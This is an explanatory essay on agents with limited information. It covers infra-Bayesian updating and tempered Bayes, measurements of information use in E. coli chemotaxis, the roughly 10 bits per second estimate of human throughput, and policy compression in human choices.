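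In advance, choosing B is the better plan because it gets the robot through whenever B or C is open, which is guaranteed to be two thirds of the time. Choosing A guarantees only a third, because C might never be open. But suppose the robot sees that C is shut and updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The chance that A is open is now at least a third, while the chance that B is open could be zero, so the robot switches to A and abandons the better plan.

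*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how infra-Bayesianism prevents this. Each distribution has an offset, an extra number for the expected reward from the cases that the observation has ruled out. A distribution in which B is never open has C open two thirds of the time, so its offset is 2/3. With offsets included, choosing B is worth 2/3 under every distribution and choosing A is worth as little as 1/3, so the robot keeps to its plan. When each set contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

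Aryal and colleagues built what they present as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the corners of each set, since the worst case always lies at one of them. They report lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in an environment with unknown probabilities. This mainly confirms that the implementation works, because the agent was designed to optimise the worst case. The agent also does well in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The test problems have few outcomes and no changing state, so they are far simpler than a real environment such as a street.

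### Giving evidence less weight

The statistician Peter Grünwald has proposed a smaller change to Bayesian updating for cases where every hypothesis may be false. The agent raises each hypothesis's probability for the evidence to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(h \mid e) \propto \pi(h)\,h(e)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the agent ignores the evidence. A smaller $\eta$ weakens the loss bound. At a fixed $\eta$, the agent's loss can exceed that of a hypothesis $h$ by at most $\tfrac{1}{\eta}\log_2\tfrac{1}{\pi(h)}$ bits, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the limit for a hypothesis with a prior of 1/8 is 30 bits instead of 3.

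For the coin watcher, a fixed $\eta$ only delays the swings. At $\eta = 0.1$, the watcher takes 100 times as many tosses to become as overconfident as at $\eta = 1$. If $\eta$ instead falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tosses so far, the odds typically stay within a factor of about 1.5 of even, so the forecast stays close to 50%.

This makes the agent slow to recognise a true hypothesis. If the coin really did land heads 60% of the time, an ordinary Bayesian would typically reach odds of about 3,300 to 1 after 100 tosses, while the cautious agent would need 10,000 tosses to reach the same odds. Grünwald chooses $\eta$ from the data by checking which values would have led to good predictions so far, so the agent must repeat its calculations for each value it tries.

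Giving evidence less weight doesn't help the robot at the jamming bridge. It still becomes sure that the bridge jams on 0.1% of crossings, only later, because that hypothesis predicts the crossings better than its rival. To estimate the delay correctly, the robot needs either a better hypothesis or a running average of how long its crossings take.

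## Measured limits in bacteria and people

The robot at the jamming bridge is hypothetical, so its sensors and memory can be whatever the example requires. For a real agent, researchers have to measure how much information gets through and compare the agent's performance with the best possible for that amount. An agent can use very little information well or waste most of a large amount. The most complete measurements come from a bacterium, whose behaviour is simple enough for researchers to calculate the best possible performance.

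### Runs and tumbles

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, finds food by chemotaxis, movement in response to chemicals. It swims roughly straight for about a second (a run), then tumbles, which points it in a new random direction, and runs again. The cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the present concentration with the recent past. If the concentration of an attractant is rising, it tends to tumble later. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer on average than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards higher concentrations.

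Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, asked how much information this takes. They used transfer entropy, the number of bits by which past concentration changes reduce an observer's uncertainty about what the cell does next, when the observer already knows what the cell has done so far. Transfer entropy is zero for a cell that ignores its surroundings. The mutual information between the concentration changes and the swimming can be positive even for such a cell, because its own swimming causes the changes. A cell that swims up a gradient meets rising concentrations even if it can't sense them.

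They then used rate-distortion theory to derive the fastest possible climb at a given information rate:

$$\frac{v_d}{v_0} \leq F\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2 \cdot I}{12\,D_r}}$$

Here $v_d$ is the cell's average speed up the gradient, $v_0$ is its swimming speed, and $I$ is the information rate in bits per second. $D_r$ measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course. $F$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how often and how sharply the cell tumbles, and it is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because $v_d$ grows with the square root of $I$, climbing the gradient twice as fast takes four times the information rate.

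According to this formula, a hundredth of a bit per second is enough for a bacterium to climb the gradient at about 6% of its swimming speed. It would need 1 bit per run, or roughly 1 bit per second, to know for certain before each tumble whether the concentration is rising.

So little information can still help because, over many steps, the errors mostly cancel while the small bias accumulates. A source that answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question correctly 56% of the time provides about 0.01 bits per answer. A walker who steps the right way 56% of the time gets only 12 steps ahead in a hundred on average, and chance can easily erase that lead. After 10,000 steps, the walker is about 1,200 steps ahead, give or take 100. A bacterium with less information climbs more slowly, but it has no minimum information rate below which it fails, unlike the robot whose position error doubles at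 each step.

### A hundredth of a bit per second

To estimate how much information the cells actually get, Mattingly and colleagues measured the concentration changes cells encounter, the cells' internal response to those changes, and the noise in that response. They inferred the concentration changes from the paths of cells swimming in a uniform concentration, since a shallow gradient hardly alters how cells swim.

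To measure the response, they stuck cells to glass. A stuck cell can't change the concentration it experiences, so this removed the feedback from swimming. They then raised and lowered the attractant by 10%, ten times each way. Fluorescent proteins showed the activity of the CheA kinases, enzymes that pass the signal from the receptors towards the motors. They measured the response in 442 cells and the spontaneous fluctuations in 262.

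Combining these measurements gave an information rate of $0.22\,g^2$ bits per second, where $g$ is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. At $g = 0.1$, the concentration rises by about 10% per millimetre. Mattingly and colleagues then tracked cells in four real gradients, recording more than 100,000 seconds of swimming in each. Their fitted formulas give the following speeds.

| Steepness (per mm) | Information rate (bits per second) | Climbing speed (share of swimming speed) | Fastest possible at that rate |
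|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.035 | 7.6% | 11.5% |

The cells climbed at about 66% of the fastest possible speed, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The journal version, *Escherichia coli chemotaxis is information limited*, gives the speed less precisely, as within a factor of two of that maximum. It adds that some of the information is irrelevant to climbing and some is lost between the kinases and the swimming.

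This is good evidence that the cells have limited information and use it efficiently. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because the bound assumes that the cell responds to the concentration's current rate of change, which a real cell can only estimate by comparing concentrations over time. But the 66% figure combines typical values from different cells and covers only one attractant in shallow gradients.

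At the other end of the pathway, a bacterium has several motors that respond to the same internal signal, so comparing them can show how much of that signal reaches each one. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) used this method and found that the motors don't significantly limit the flow of information in weak gradients. Its figure for the sensory side came from fitting a model to an earlier experimental estimate, so the study doesn't independently check how much information the cells acquire.

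### Far below the physical limit

The 2021 measurements didn't explain why the cells get so little information. Attractant molecules reach a cell at random, so even a perfect sensor would measure the concentration with some error. In 1977, the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated this error and argued that bacteria sense concentrations almost as accurately as it allows. Fadelli (2022) reported in *Information processing constrains how E. coli bacteria navigate chemical gradients* that Mattingly's group planned to test the more general hypothesis that living things process information nearly as well as physics allows.

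*E. coli* senses far less accurately than the random arrival of molecules would allow. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated how well a perfect observer could infer the current rate of change in concentration, either from every molecule that arrives or from the kinase activity alone. In shallow gradients, a typical cell's kinases held at most about 1.4% of the information in the arrivals. The share rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient considered, mainly because the perfect observer was already doing well there and gained little more. Even cells at the 95th percentile were only about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell. The journal version is titled *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (2026).

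The perfect observer doesn't get much information either. For a shallow gradient, the limit is approximately

$$I_{\text{arrivals}} \approx \frac{r_0\, g^2 \sigma_v^2 \tau_v^2}{2\ln 2}\ \text{bits per second}$$

where $r_0$ is the number of molecules arriving per second, $\sigma_v$ is the typical size of the cell's speed along the gradient, and $\tau_v$ is how long that speed persists. At a concentration of 1 micromolar, about 120,000 molecules arrive per second. In a gradient that rises by 5% per millimetre, they carry only about 0.045 bits per second about how the concentration is changing. Most of the variation in arrivals is chance.

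Berg and Purcell assumed that a cell must tell within a single run whether it is going up or down a chemical gradient. Mattingly and colleagues restated this as a minimum signal-to-noise ratio of 16/3, then simulated cells that still climbed at a ratio of 0.15. The cells could do this because progress adds up over many runs, even if individual runs are unreliable.

They also disputed an estimate that put a marine bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, within a factor of about 6 of the limit. The estimate assumed that the cell averages molecule arrivals over 0.1 seconds, but the signal lasts about 0.45 seconds. Because the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the cube of the averaging time, a perfect observer that used the full 0.45 seconds would have a ratio about 90 times higher, which puts the bacterium much further from the limit.

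The best climbing speed grows with the square root of the information rate, so a cell with 1% of the available information should climb at about a tenth of the ideal speed, and a cell with 10% at about a third. Simulations agreed well with this prediction.

Mattingly and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap. The cell has to work across a wide range of concentrations, and its receptors for different chemicals share one array, which weakens the response to each. Its signal must be strong enough to overcome the randomness of the motors, and amplifying it may add noise. A better sensor might use more energy than it would help the cell gain. Laboratory strains may also have had little need for one, since researchers have long selected them by how well they migrate as a group, and group migration creates steep gradients that are easy to sense. If a single cell came near the limit,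 that would show that *E. coli* can build such a sensor and that something else, such as energy use or a competing task, usually outweighs the benefit.

### Does the lost information slow the cells down?

Robert Endres, a biophysicist at Imperial College London, accepts that *E. coli* uses about 1% of the information available to it, but doubts that this makes the cells poor at climbing chemical gradients. In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026), he argues that the way the cells move protects them from noise.

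Suppose that a cell's runs last 1.1 seconds on average going up the gradient and 0.9 seconds going down. Noise that lengthens or shortens each run by up to half a second, equally often, leaves these averages unchanged, so the cell climbs just as fast. Endres derives this for shallow gradients, where the average speed is proportional to the steepness and doesn't depend on the noise.

Larger cells such as the slime mould *Dictyostelium* don't have this protection, because they estimate the direction of the gradient and then move that way. An error of 60 degrees to either side halves their progress, so opposite errors don't cancel. When Endres plots data for *Dictyostelium* against the signal-to-noise ratio, the data fall on a single curve, but the results of a model fitted to *E. coli* data don't.

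The two positions may be compatible, because Endres varies the noise while holding the strength of the cell's response fixed. A cell with less noise could respond more strongly to the same change in concentration before noise dominated its tumbling, and so climb the gradient faster. *E. coli* may therefore lose little speed to noise at its current response strength and still climb more slowly than a less noisy cell could with a stronger response. Endres's calculation assumes that the noise is independent and symmetrical, and he says the result may differ for other kinds of noise or steeper gradients.

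In his commentary on the group's study, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026), Endres calls the study compelling but notes that its simulations rely on the same information-theoretic framework as its predictions. He wants biochemically detailed simulations as an independent check. He also points out that climbing speed may be the wrong standard, because noise produces occasional very long runs, which could help a cell explore when food is patchy. Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola have argued that the cells follow a maximin strategy, which secures the highest minimum intake whatever the pattern of food, much as an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case in a set.

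### Ten bits per second

Measurements of people are cruder because researchers usually can't calculate the best possible performance at an everyday task. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. They found similar throughput across tasks involving typing, movement, perception and memory.

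*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, describes a person's information rate as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that they eliminate per second. For typing, this is characters per second multiplied by the entropy of each character.

A fast typist might produce 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry $\log_2 27 = 4.75$ bits, and the typist would produce 48 bits per second. But English is predictable. After "q" the next letter is nearly always "u", and longer passages narrow the possibilities much further. Shannon had people guess successive letters of a text and estimated the entropy at roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. At 1 bit per character, the typist produces 10 bits per second.

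The same keystrokes can count as 48 bits per second or 10, depending on how much the analyst assumes the reader can predict. The lower figure is more sensible for ordinary prose, because earlier letters often narrow the choice among the 27 keys, as "q" does. Neither calculation allows for typing errors, which would reduce the information that reaches the reader.

### What the count leaves out

The calculation counts only differences that change the text. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* explains, hitting the same key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing. The extra rotations that Kirsh and Maglio recorded in Tetris wouldn't count either if the shape would have landed in the same place without them.

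The measured rate depends on the task as well as the person. Striking a key harder makes a louder note on a piano but doesn't change the letter a typist produces. If a pianist could reliably choose among eight levels of force for each of 10 notes a second, force alone could carry up to 30 bits per second. A typist may control force just as finely, and is also staying upright in a chair, but the typing rate includes neither. The rate for one task is therefore only a lower limit on the information in everything the person is doing.

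The estimate is justified as a rate for chosen tasks, but not for behaviour as a whole. It can leave out movement that varies at random, which carries no information about the task however many muscles it involves. But it also leaves out posture, which isn't random because the body corrects it in response to balance and touch.

The comparison with the senses is weaker still. For *E. coli*, both information rates concern how fast the concentration is changing, so the cell loses about 99% of the information it could have about that change. The human ratio of one to 100 million compares the information in a task's outcome with everything the senses pick up. Most of that, such as the grain of the typist's desk, has nothing to do with the text, so the ratio mainly reflects how much of the scene is irrelevant. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* compares the 10 bits per second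 with about 8 million for a high-quality YouTube stream, but most of those bits also describe details that no viewer will act on.

Slow output can still require a lot of processing. A chess player who spends a minute choosing among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per second, even if they examine dozens of positions first. Zheng and Meister ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to process 10 bits per second. It may be partly because finding the right 10 bits takes far more computation than expressing them.

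The survey is still evidence of some common limit, since such different tasks give similar rates. It doesn't show where the limit is, and people also design keyboards and games to suit their own speed. If the limit is in the brain, higher-bandwidth connections to machines won't remove it. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink brain implant with very many channels might eventually convey language about as fast as a phone call.

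### Planning around the obstacles that matter

One line of research on how people cope with limited capacity concerns planning. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that people simplify their mental representation of a task. In their model, the planner chooses a simplified version of the task by weighing how well the resulting plan would work in the real task against how complex the simplified version is. Standard accounts instead assume that a person has a complete representation of the task and saves effort by using shortcuts to search it.

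Suppose a wall blocks the straight 10-step route through a maze, and going round it takes 14 steps. A person who leaves the wall out of their mental map will walk into it and need 20 steps in all, so including it saves 6. Another wall stands right next to the start but blocks neither route. Including it saves nothing, so the model leaves it out however easy it would be to remember. If people simply represented whatever was nearby, they would include it.

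In the experiments, people found their way through mazes on a screen and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They mostly represented the obstacles relevant to their route. This is consistent with using limited capacity efficiently, but the experiments don't measure that capacity in bits, and reports of awareness are indirect evidence of what people used while planning.

As with any compression, finding the right simplification could take more effort than it saves. People may rely on quick cues that usually identify the relevant walls. If so, they should make more mistakes in mazes where those cues are misleading.

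### Favouring common actions

The other line of research tests the choice rule that trades reward against bits of information about the state. Psychologists call this trade-off policy compression. They measure a policy's complexity by the mutual information between states and actions, which they estimate by counting how often a subject takes each action in each state.

Suppose a person has to learn which of four keys to press for each of four equally common pictures. Key A is correct for two of the pictures, B for the third and C for the fourth, while D is never correct. Pressing the right key every time takes 1.5 bits. If a correct press earns one point and each bit costs half a point, the rule predicts these choices:

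| Picture | Key A | Key B | Key C | Key D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or second (A is correct) | 89% | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Third (B is correct) | 44% | 44% | 11% | 0% |
| Fourth (C is correct) | 44% | 11% | 44% | 0% |

The person is right two thirds of the time and uses 0.25 bits. When they get the third or fourth picture wrong, they press A four times as often as the other wrong key they use. Someone who also used 0.25 bits but spread their errors evenly over the three wrong keys would be right only 56% of the time. Errors that favour the common key can therefore be a sign that a person is using limited capacity well.

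People make errors of this kind. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) report that across a set of tasks, people favoured the actions they took most often overall, so their choices carried less information about the state. The bias was stronger when several states shared the same best action, as with the first two pictures above, and it grew as people had more to remember. They found that models without policy compression couldn't explain these results.

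A simple habit of repeating common actions would also produce some bias, so the bias alone is weak evidence for the rule. Its changes with shared actions and memory load are better evidence, because the rule predicts both. These changes are still only consistent with a limit, because greater memory load could leave a person with fewer bits for each choice or make each bit take more effort, and the two explanations predict similar errors.

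Fitting the rule to data also leaves room for error. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* studied mice that reported which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. It treated $\beta$, which sets how strongly rewards affect choices, as a free parameter. Adjusting $\beta$ can fit almost any overall level of accuracy, so the rule has to be tested on whether it predicts the pattern of errors.

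That study also had to smooth the rewards across neighbouring contrast levels, to account for mice confusing patterns of similar contrast. The basic rule does not include such confusion. Confusion of this kind also made people depart from the rule when they judged numbers of red balls.

The rule is also a less plausible description of people when there are many possible actions, because it gives every action a probability. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* considers people who choose from only a sample of the actions. It connects the information-theoretic approach to the Hick–Hyman law, an older finding that response times grow with the logarithm of the number of equally likely options. By this law, going from four options to eight slows people down as much as going from two to four, since each adds 1 bit. Going from eight options to a thousand adds only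 about 7 bits, but an agent that evaluated every option separately would have 125 times as much work. Considering only a sample would avoid most of that work, although the agent would sometimes miss the best action.
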